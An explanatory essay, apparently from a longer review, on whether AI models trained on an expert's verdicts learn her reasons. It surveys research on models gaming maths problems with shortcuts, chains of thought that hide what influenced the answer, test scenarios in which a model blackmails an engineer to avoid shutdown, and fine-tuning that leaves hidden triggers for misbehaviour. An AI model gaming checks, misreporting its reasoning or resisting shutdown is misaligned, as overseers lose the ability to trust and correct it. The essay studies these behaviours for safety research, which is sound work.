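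In one example from Ren and colleagues, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, then tested nearby numbers until six consecutive primes gave the right product. They count this as a hack because the search replaced the number theory that the problem was meant to test. How much that matters depends on what the problem is for. The solution is poor evidence that the model knows the intended number theory, but the matching product proves its answer, because every whole number has only one factorisation into primes.

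The researchers then told three strong models not to use shortcuts and let them reply that they could not solve a problem rigorously. On 1,008 attempts at hard problems, the strictest instructions reduced the flagged share from 22.3% to 6.9% and accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%. The models declined to answer 22.5% of the time, having never declined before. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%, but it should have risen if the models could derive the answers they used to guess. The models mostly had no derivation to replace the shortcut, so they abstained.

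Ren and colleagues conclude that the lost score had mostly come from shortcuts, but their figures support this only narrowly. Of the 8.2-point fall in accuracy, 4.8 points came from hacked answers and 3.4 from answers that the panel had accepted as properly derived. The instruction therefore also made models give up on problems they could solve. On competition mathematics, however, one version of the instruction raised the share of properly derived correct answers from 51.9% to 56.2%, so at least some of the shortcuts there had been unnecessary.

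### How far to trust the graders

All these percentages depend on who did the grading. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between graders, is 0 if they agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Jin and colleagues had a second physician grade 34 of the cases. Kappa was 0.70 for the reasoning, 0.56 for the medical knowledge and 0.47 for the description of the image, which was also the part in which the graders found the most flaws. The puzzle graders agreed more overall, with a kappa of 0.70 across all kinds of rules.

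Knowledge of the subject also seems to matter. Across the nine specialties, physicians in those where more cases were answered correctly also found a larger share of the hidden flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Differences between the specialties' cases could explain part of this correlation. But a grader who cannot solve a problem may well miss the flaws in someone else's solution, which is a worry if Ruth is grading arguments about plans unlike any she knows.

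Ren and colleagues describe their hacking rates as lower bounds because their AI panel missed more hacks than it falsely reported. On the expert-labelled solutions, it missed 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. At those error rates, the panel would undercount hacks if their true share was above roughly 30% and overcount them if it was below. The panel flagged only 2.2% of the textbook solutions, so its false alarms must be rarer on easy problems. For strong models on hard problems, the true rates could be higher or lower than the reported ones.

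A correct answer can hide flawed reasoning from a grader. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, studied 20,964 pupil answers, each with a short explanation, to 15 questions on Eedi, a mathematics teaching platform. Asked for (−8) − (−5), a pupil might write that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that there are negatives, so the answer is −3. That is correct, but the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3. Human raters found 343 correct answers with flawed reasoning, and 71% of them came from two questions in which a common mistake led to the right number. Ruth's archive has the same weakness, since her rule and the proof rule give the same verdict on most of its plans.

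The researchers trained small language models on these data. The models recognised nearly every wrong answer but caught fewer than 58% of the correct answers with flawed reasoning. When they missed one, they had usually given more weight to the answer than to the explanation. Gemini 3 Flash, a more capable model, caught 84%, but with about four false alarms for every real case. The researchers also gave it 400 model-written solutions to competition problems, all containing errors that people had marked. It found 93.5% of the errors when the final answer was wrong but only 83% when the answer was right. The errors behind right answers may have been subtler, but the result fits the pattern in the pupils' work.

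False alarms are hard to avoid when flawed reasoning is rare. In a follow-up, *The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) tested Gemma 4, a model that can run on an ordinary computer. Out of every 1,000 answers, about 16 are correct but badly reasoned. With a mark scheme showing the expected reasoning, Gemma would catch 13 of these, but it would also flag about 108 of the 600 answers that are correct and well reasoned, or about eight false alarms for each flaw caught. The mark scheme did not help Gemma catch more flaws, but without it the model would have wrongly flagged about 152 of the 600.

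People who agree with a verdict also tend to be less critical of the reasoning behind it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an AI model's judgement of a moral scenario with an explanation. Some explanations were sound, and the researchers had introduced errors into the others. Participants reported an error in 69% of the explanations that contained a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and only 39% of those with a missing step, compared with 16% of the sound ones. The more participants agreed with the verdict, the more they trusted the system (a correlation of 0.82) and the less likely they were to report an error (−0.29).

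Park and colleagues acknowledge that noticing an error can also make people agree less, so this does not show that agreeing with a verdict makes people careless. Their finding about missing steps matters more for Ruth. If her emulation only looks for a proof, its review will leave out the worst case but may contain no false statements. Readers were least likely to spot omissions, and AI judges also found them the hardest to catch. When told to look for missing premises, the judges caught 90% of them but also flagged half of the sound explanations.

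### Whether the written reasons produced the answer

Even a perfect grader could grade only the reasoning a model states. Beger and colleagues checked whether each model's grid followed from the rule it gave, and it did in over 90% of the cases they examined. That makes the rule a plausible account of how the model solved the puzzle, but a model could also find the grid another way and then write a rule to fit. Psychologists found that experts can also misreport how they use cues.

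Many current models write a *chain of thought*, a series of steps that comes before the answer. Researchers can test whether these steps accurately explain the answer by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the answer, so an accurate account would mention it. Chen and colleagues ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young, who repeated the experiment with 12 models in *Lie to Me* (2026), reports that Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

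In Young's version, the models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases in which it had changed their answer. Individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the standard for counting a mention was broader, and the model itself may have changed in the meantime. A second method of counting mentions in the same responses gave DeepSeek-R1 a rate of 94.8%. So there is no single reliable figure for how often models fail to mention what influenced them, but both studies found that they sometimes do.

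Models mentioned some kinds of hint much more often than others. They mentioned the hint 79.4% of the time when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% when it was presented as a professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own earlier choice. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who graded only the explanation meant for users would have missed most of them.

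The problem also appears without artificial hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues gave models ordinary questions. They concluded that models often lean towards an answer because of how the question is phrased, and then write reasons to support it.

Other researchers change the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut the chain off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. If a model already gives its final answer after two sentences out of ten, it had probably settled on that answer before writing the other eight. How much the answer depended on the chain varied greatly from task to task. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaced the whole chain with three dots, or planted a mistake that implied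 the opposite answer. Models had often settled on an answer before they wrote the reasons for it.

The reasoning text can also influence a model's answer without the model disclosing it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports this result from inserting sentences into a model's reasoning, such as an instruction to avoid mentioning Einstein together with an absurd or plausible excuse.

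Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each reasoning step separately. They stopped a small model after every step, let it finish 50 times from there, and recorded the share of runs that reached its original answer. A step's importance is how much it changes that share. In one geometry problem, the step where the model found a sign error raised the share from about 52% to 94%, while a similar-sounding earlier step didn't change it. Across several sets of mathematics problems, only about 2% of steps clearly moved the share by more than 10 percentage points.

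Measured by the same method, 58% of the model's ordinary responses to 100 moral dilemmas contained at least one reasoning step that mattered, but only 15% did when the model was given a hint. The hint had usually determined the answer before the reasoning began.

Du and colleagues point out that a logically necessary step can still score zero, because the model would have worked out the same thing if it had started again from the previous step. They also trained AI judges to pick out the steps that mattered. The best judges reached about half of the highest achievable score when the final answer was wrong, but only 10–20% of it when the answer was right. The models that wrote the chains were small, so larger ones may differ. But if the result holds more widely, people and programs can learn little from the text of a correct solution about which steps mattered.

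### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes look at the computation itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025; summarised in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025) traces what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answers short questions. When the model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, one path through the network estimates the rough size of the total while another works out the last digit. A total somewhere in the nineties that ends in 5 must be 95. If someone then asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

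A grader would give that explanation full marks because it describes a valid way to reach the right answer, but the model used a different method. Anthropic's researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written, but had to find its own way to do the sums. An emulation of Ruth could likewise learn to write her arguments separately from learning to reach her verdicts.

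When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see it compute the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, which matched its written steps. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they found no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

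Tracing is still slow and incomplete. In 2025 it captured only a fraction of the computation even for short questions, and people needed hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. The researchers' tools may also have produced some of what they saw. Nobody could have used tracing to check Ruth's emulation on a full safety plan.

### The dispute over AI reasoning in 2026

By 2026, some researchers who doubt these written reasons and some of the people who build the models were impatient with each other. Quanta Magazine interviewed both for *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University agrees that chains of thought improve answers but denies that they describe any reasoning. When his laboratory replaced a model's correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones, the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Researchers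 at New York University had found in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps. Kambhampati compares the text to mumbling to jog one's memory. He argues that the model retrieves something close to an answer from the many examples in its training, and that the text makes it more likely to retrieve the right one.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects much of the critical research. He attributes a well-known negative result from Apple to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and says models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Bubeck says the model reasoned as a human would, and that anyone can read its chain of thought. But OpenAI published only a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Outside researchers therefore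 cannot use it to test whether the original steps produced the proof.

Whether a model reasons and whether its chain of thought accurately records that reasoning are separate questions, and neither side's best evidence settles both. If a model answers just as well with dots in place of words, the words were not needed, but it may still have reasoned inside the network. In an example from Anthropic, Claude was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it internally represented Texas before it answered Austin. When researchers replaced Texas with California inside the network, it answered Sacramento. The answer depended on the intermediate step, which is hard to explain if the model had only memorised an answer to the question. Conversely, a model can solve a famous problem even if its chain of thought doesn't accurately record how it did so. The researchers whom Quanta Magazine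 interviewed also accepted that findings about small, open models may not apply to the newest commercial ones, whose workings are secret.

Bubeck would rather talk about what the models can do than why they can do it. Melanie Mitchell, whose puzzle study is part of the dispute, grants that this is sometimes reasonable. Biologists use AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes even though nobody knows exactly which statistical associations it uses to make them. But Mitchell wants models to be right for the right reasons so that people can trust them, including in fields where nobody can easily verify the answer.

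### When a checked conclusion is enough

The case for ignoring how a model reached its answer is strongest in mathematics. In 2026, AI systems produced many proofs that a computer could check. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, relies on Lean, a language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a program can confirm every step. If the program accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its assumptions, even if the model found the proof by trial and error and its chain of thought was nonsense. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

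Lean checks only the reasoning stated in a proof. That is enough here because the proof is complete, so a reader does not have to trust whoever wrote it or wonder what they left out. Six primes that multiply to the right number are convincing for the same reason.

A safety review is not complete in this way. Lean would accept the proof that Ruth rejected, because its conclusion follows from its assumptions. Ruth objected to one of those assumptions, and no proof checker can test whether it is true. Many other research judgements do not even have a formal statement to check. A researcher has to decide which problem deserves the next year of work, or whether an experiment on today's models is evidence about much stronger ones. The answer may take years, and if the researcher chooses one project over another, nobody may ever learn what they would have found on the other.

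Engineers can still check parts of such judgements, and rejections are easier to check than acceptances. If the emulation rejects a plan and describes how a hostile system could escape, engineers can test the escape, and it does not matter how the emulation thought of it. If the emulation accepts a plan, that implies no escape exists. Even if engineers try a hundred attacks and all of them fail, they still have to rely on the emulation's judgement about attacks nobody has tried.

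## Training on conclusions compared with training on reasons

Ruth can usually explain why she accepted or rejected a plan, so the makers of her emulation could train it on her reasons as well as her verdicts. This should help where several rules fit the verdicts. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes the same gap in the data companies use to train chatbots, in which a person picks the better of two answers. One pick can rest on several unrelated or even conflicting reasons. In experiments, learners that get reasons often do better on unfamiliar questions. However, a few contrary examples can undo what they learned, and some learners copy only the form of the reasoning.

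### Marking a cue as irrelevant

One of the simplest things an expert can tell a learner is that a cue doesn't matter. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built this into training. A network normally learns by reducing its *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. They added a term that grows when the network relies on anything an expert has marked as irrelevant:

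L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ × ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives to that class. The second term penalises wrong reasons. Aₙᵢ is 1 if the expert marked feature i of example n as irrelevant, and the derivative measures how much a small change in that feature would change the network's predictions. The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, small.

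Suppose an emulation of Ruth computes the probability ŷ of accepting a plan by applying the logistic function to a × (proof) + b × (worst case). If Ruth marks the proof as irrelevant, the penalty for that plan is λ₁a²(1 − 2ŷ)². This is close to λ₁a² when ŷ is near 0 or 1, so training pushes a towards zero and leaves b free.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits, which their network normally classified with 96% accuracy. They added a small grey square to a random corner of each picture. In the training pictures, the square's shade was 255 − 25 times the digit, so the shade revealed the answer, but in the test pictures the shade was random. The network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. When they penalised it for using the squares, its test accuracy returned to normal.

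This kind of advice can also greatly reduce the number of training examples a network needs. On a set of tiny coloured images, a network needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy, but fewer than 100 when the researchers penalised it for using any pixels except the four corners, which were enough to determine the answer.

The method needs an expert who knows which cue is misleading and can point to it in the input. That is easy when the cue is a grey square but hard when it is part of a safety plan. If Ruth marked the whole proof as irrelevant, the emulation would also learn to ignore the proof's assumptions, and she rejected one of the plans because of a bad assumption.

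Ross and colleagues also suggest a method for when nobody knows which cue is misleading. They train one network, find the features it relies on most, and train a second network with a penalty for using those features. On the digits, the second network already matched the normal accuracy. Ruth could likewise choose among several emulations that rely on different cues, which would take less of her time than annotating every review.

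### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

An expert's full written solution gives a learner much more than a list of cues to avoid. *Outcome supervision* trains a model on whether its final answer is right, while *process supervision* trains it on the individual steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on primary-school arithmetic problems. One model learned from only those of its own attempts that reached the right number, and another learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. The study also tested both with a reward model, a second model that scores 96 candidate solutions so the system can choose among them.

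| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers only, plus reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions, plus reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The models made about the same number of final errors, but the one that had learned only from answers more often reached a right answer by a wrong step. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day, and the model had to work out how many he uses every two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and correctly answered 12. Without the reward model, the answer-only model gave both a right answer and sound steps on about 61% of all problems, compared with about 69% for the other model. The figures for wrong steps are rough, since the 19.8% could be anywhere from 8% to 32% depending on whether one or both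 human raters had to object.

The reward model was trained only on labels for whether solutions ended in the right answer, yet its scores agreed more with people's judgements of the steps (85%) than with those labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When they trained the answers-only model against these scores, its rate of wrong steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

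Training on outcome labels can teach good reasoning when bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that arithmetic meets this condition unusually well. In Ruth's archive, looking for a proof gives the right verdict 96% of the time, so training on the verdicts does little to discourage it.

Better steps did not noticeably help on unfamiliar problems. The researchers' models all got 60–70% of pre-algebra questions from another collection wrong, with no clear pattern by type of supervision. Lightman and colleagues (2023) had more success with harder competition mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Their reward model trained on labelled steps picked a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers, and it also did better on recent mathematics and science exams.

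Many newer reasoning models are again trained on outcomes, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model tries many lines of reasoning, and a program rewards those that end in a correct answer. This works well where a program can check the answer. Uesato and colleagues recommend process supervision where no reliable and complete check exists, as is the case for most of Ruth's verdicts.

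### The same code with an innocent purpose

A learner may also infer reasons that nobody has written down. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* a chatbot (trained an existing model further) on examples of programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. They fine-tuned another copy on the same code, but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. This copy did not misbehave on unrelated subjects.

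*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original researchers explained the result by the teaching purpose, which accounts for the code without any malice on the assistant's part. Since the code was identical, the difference must have come from the requests. Training on an expert's conclusions can therefore have very different results depending on why the expert appears to have reached them.

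Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this into a general technique. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, with the answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned to do both. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When tested without the instruction, this model answered new questions in English, though still often in capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so there is less pressure during training to change how the model behaves in general.

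Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the insecure code likewise prevented most of the broader misbehaviour, as did a prompt explaining that the model's code often contains subtle errors. A placebo prompt with very similar wording but no mention of errors did not help. Tan and colleagues argue that the teaching purpose works the same way as these prompts. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the prompts that brought out the unwanted behaviour most strongly before training suppressed it best afterwards. The technique has also been useful in production training, where *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a 75–90% reduction in the misalignment that followed when models learned to cheat on tasks.

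The makers of Ruth's emulation could try something similar. If many of her old reviews were for a conference that accepted only plans with formal guarantees, the makers could state that requirement at the top of each of those reviews. The emulation might then be less likely to treat proofs as Ruth's own standard.

But the training may still cause misalignment in a narrower set of contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned new models on the insecure code requested for teaching, then rewrote the standard test questions to resemble the training requests, for example by mentioning materials for a class. GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to the original questions, but 7.1% of its answers to the rewritten ones were misaligned. Copies trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to either set, so mentioning class materials was not enough to cause the effect. For GPT-4o, the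 rate on the rewritten questions was only 0.3%.

Inoculation prompts can also leave triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on answers that fitted Hitler's biography, with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no prompt, most of the models rarely or never called themselves Hitler. But some often did when told never to adopt unexpected characters, apparently because that instruction resembled the training prompt. In other experiments, training models on their own outputs or including written reasoning usually reduced such effects but did not remove them. An emulation of Ruth might likewise return to the proof rule whenever a plan mentioned a conference.

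Standard questions can also miss changes that appear without a trigger. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested 104 combinations of models and training data. In one example, fine-tuning on insecure code left the score on the eight usual questions at zero but shifted a measure of discrimination by 0.18.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that the models are adopting a malicious character. They measured how close each test question was to the training examples in the original model's internal representation. The fine-tuned model tended to give worse answers to closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and a score for evil. They averaged over groups of up to 20 questions, so the correlation for single questions is probably weaker. When they told an ordinary model to act evil, its answers showed no such pattern.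 Changing the format of the training examples but not their content, such as by turning bad medical advice into code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

Adding a teaching purpose to a request changes its wording as well as its apparent motive, so similarity between prompts might explain some of Betley and colleagues' result. The placebo prompt would be harder to explain this way, because it closely resembled a prompt that worked. Similarity and motive may also overlap as explanations, since a model's internal representation of a request can reflect its purpose as well as its format.

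### Teaching a model why

AI companies have begun to state reasons openly in their training. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models largely replaces a list of principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. When OpenAI updated its Model Spec in October 2026, it wrote that it was exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter. Neither document is evidence that the approach works, but Anthropic has published experiments on it.

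*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where an AI agent can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. The model misbehaved in 22% of the tests. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses with instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of responses but explained why more often in the second, and training on that set reduced the rate to about 3%.

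All of that training used scenarios much like the test. The researchers also wrote conversations less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives carefully reasoned advice. Three million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, and the model trained on it also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on demonstrations close to the test lowered the test score but didn't improve behaviour in the broader audit.

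These comparisons isolate the effect of reasons less cleanly than the insecure code experiment did. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution better, which could have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons for it. When the researchers left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. "Reasoning" here also means only the reasoning stated to the user.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

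One small experiment is a reason to interpret such results cautiously. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a model on maths solutions that put the final answer in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. The model boxed 10.3% of those answers. When each training solution began with "I always put my final answer in a box" (written with the usual formatting command), the figure rose to 94.5%. But an unrelated sentence, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", also raised it, to 62.5%, and the researchers could not explain why.

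Part of the benefit of adding reasons might therefore come from something other than their content. The sentence about boxes also states a rule without a reason. De la Fuente and Conmy ran fuller tests on two traits, concern for animals and self-preservation. Training on responses that gave more explicit reasons for a trait produced more of that trait in new situations. The weaker versions still contained practical reasons, so these tests compared different kinds of reasons rather than the presence and absence of reasons.

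### Explanations against examples

The closest experiment to Ruth's case used examples that fitted two motives equally well. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which a model dispatches trading ships, either to maximise profit or to follow a charter of seven rules. They first trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both copies on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

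The examples, like most of Ruth's verdicts, could not settle which rule was right, but the documents did. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the other motive. After that, the charter copy followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit copy chose profit 46% of the time. Yet in conversation the charter copy still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

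Explanations also only partly taught models to follow rules that the examples didn't demonstrate. In another test, the documents covered all seven rules but the examples demonstrated only five. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy trained on unrelated documents. For the smaller Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone following them.

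The type of later training also mattered. When the researchers replaced imitation with reinforcement learning on the ambiguous examples, the charter documents had much less effect on a Gemma 4 model that answered without reasoning first. A version that did reason first sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose profit, so someone who read only the first part of its reasoning would have predicted the wrong choice.

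Baines and colleagues worked mainly in one invented setting and say that companies may use better methods. But if the result holds for expert judgement, the makers of Ruth's emulation should prioritize plans on which the proof rule and the worst-case rule disagree. A few dozen verdicts on such plans might teach the emulation more than a large collection of essays about worst cases. This sensitivity to a few verdicts could also do harm. If Ruth had approved a few colleagues' plans too easily because they contained impressive proofs, those reviews might outweigh everything she wrote about her principles.

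The effects of training may still last longer when it includes explanations. De la Fuente and Conmy further trained two versions of a model that other researchers had trained to adopt a philosophical outlook meant to reduce self-interested misbehaviour. One version had been trained only on example responses, while the other had first been trained on documents about the outlook. After the further training, which used ordinary, unrelated questions, the version trained only on responses lost up to 88% of its improvement and the other lost up to 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

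### Copying how a teacher reasons

Companies often train a small model on the written reasoning of a larger one, a method called *distillation*. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that reasoning the small model learns. The first phrase in the title refers to a man who tried to copy how people in the city of Handan walked, failed, and forgot his own way of walking.

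Hu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, with six smaller models trained on its reasoning. On arithmetic, logic and everyday causal questions, DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning for the problems that took people longer. The correlation between its reasoning length and human response times averaged 0.64. The smaller models wrote about as much as DeepSeek-R1 overall, but they did not lengthen their reasoning for the same problems. Their correlation with human response times averaged 0.34, lower than the 0.53 of comparable models that had not been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

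The students still answered more accurately, averaging 90.0% compared with 85.7% for the models without distillation. Anyone who looked only at the answers, or at the total amount of reasoning, would have concluded that the distillation had worked.

Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to a difference in what each kind of training rewards. Reinforcement learning preserves a long chain of reasoning only if it leads to a correct answer, while distillation trains the student to reproduce every word, whether it is a crucial step or filler. They conclude that human-like reasoning comes from active reinforcement, not passive imitation.

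That conclusion is broader than their evidence. They studied one reinforcement-trained teacher, which was also much larger than most of its students. Baines and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can weaken a motive that a model has learned from documents. The length of a model's reasoning is also a crude measure of effort, and researchers dispute whether it reflects real computation. Still, the result points to a mistake that an emulation trained on Ruth's written reviews could make. It might write three paragraphs about hostile systems for every plan because her reviews usually contain three, even though Ruth spends an hour on one plan and five minutes on another. The emulation's makers could check for this if they had recorded how long each review took her.

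## Emulations of particular people on questions they had not addressed

Ruth is invented, but researchers have emulated real people and compared the emulations with the people themselves. Most of these emulations predict questionnaire answers or simple choices. One benchmark comes closer to emulating safety researchers, because it gives models research problems that a particular scientist later worked on.

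### A researcher's next topic

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built this benchmark for *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* They collected the first-author papers of 217 prominent AI researchers and sorted each person's papers into topics, with at least two topics per person and three papers per topic. They ordered each person's topics by average publication date, used the newest as the test, and let models learn from the older ones. The test papers were typically about two years newer than the rest. A researcher's favourite methods and phrases should help little on a new topic, but a characteristic way of framing problems might carry over.

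The main results cover 100 of the researchers, whose papers ten doctoral students marked up by hand. From each introduction, the students copied out the background, the motivation, the approach and the solution. A model then read the background of a test paper and wrote an approach and a solution of its own. Gu and colleagues compared five conditions, which differed in what else the model saw:

- nothing else
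- papers by other researchers, chosen at random
- the same researcher's papers on earlier topics, which is the real test
- the same researcher's other papers on the newest topic
- the motivation and core idea of the very paper the model was trying to match

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored each answer from 1 to 5 for similarity to the real paper. It also gave five scores for consistency with the researcher, covering starting premises, strategic preferences (such as theory over applications), argument structure, vocabulary, and avoidance of approaches the researcher has criticised. For example, an answer emulating someone who objects to brute-force data fitting should not propose collecting more data and training on it. The table gives the average of the five consistency scores.

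| What the model saw | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 | Qwen-3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 4.18 | 3.81 | 3.52 | 3.09 |
| Other researchers' papers | 4.10 | 3.63 | 3.36 | 2.88 |
| Same researcher, earlier topics | 4.22 | 3.81 | 3.56 | 3.12 |
| Same researcher, newest topic | 4.40 | 4.02 | 4.03 | 3.58 |
| The paper's own core idea | 4.50 | 4.17 | 4.17 | 3.71 |

All four models did better with the researcher's earlier papers than with unrelated papers by other people. Gu and colleagues take this gap as evidence that models respond to who the researcher is. But compared with no papers, the researcher's own papers changed the average score by less than 0.05 points and made the answers slightly less similar to the real paper, so most of the gap came from unrelated papers lowering the scores. The researcher's papers raised only one consistency score for all four models, the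 one for avoiding approaches the researcher had criticised.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of papers. GPT-5.1 scored 4.10 with strangers' papers, while Llama 3.1 scored only 3.71 even when given the researcher's own idea, so the scores must partly measure general quality. They also depend on the paper the model was trying to match. GPT-5-nano could see the real solution when it compared each answer with a profile of the researcher's thinking. A model had drawn up that profile from the same paper as well as earlier ones. An answer could therefore gain points for reaching the right idea for the topic, whatever reasoning had led to it.

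This makes the jump between the third and fourth rows hard to interpret. Gu and colleagues see it as a sign that the models had failed to extract a way of thinking from the earlier topics. But even a model that had extracted one would probably do better after reading more about the new topic.

### What the human graders found

Three senior doctoral students graded one answer per researcher from each of two models in two of the conditions. They judged whether each answer was unrelated to the researcher's thinking, only imitated past papers, tried and failed to apply the researcher's thinking, or applied it successfully.

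| Model and papers supplied | No relation | Simple imitation | Failed attempt | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B, earlier topics | 11% | 58% | 31% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1, earlier topics | 9% | 51% | 38% | 2% |
| Qwen-3 235B, newest topic | 3% | 35% | 60% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1, newest topic | 3% | 26% | 67% | 4% |

When emulations were based only on the person's earlier work, over half of the answers were simple imitation, and at most 2% applied the person's thinking to the new topic. With two successes in 100, the true rate could be up to about 7%, which would still be low.

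In one example of imitation, the new problem was whether language models can teach other models by explaining things to them. In the real paper, the researcher gave a teacher model a limited number of explanations and had it work out what its student did not understand. Qwen-3 was given two of the researcher's earlier papers, one on drawing inferences from sentences that contain words such as "and" and "or", and the other on grading pupils' short answers. It started from the first paper and treated explanation as another case of handling complex structures. The grading paper, which looked for what a pupil had partly understood, was arguably the closer precedent.

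The graders agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.43, so the distinction between simple imitation and a failed attempt is unclear. They also graded only answers from models. A close colleague who had read the same papers might not have predicted the researcher's approach often either.

The instructions may have lowered the success rate too. The standard prompt described the model as a brilliant researcher facing a new challenge and offered the old papers as possible inspiration. It did not include a question about what their author would do, so a model could reasonably borrow a method from the papers or ignore them. But the test papers were already public, so the models may have read some of them in training, which should have made success easier.

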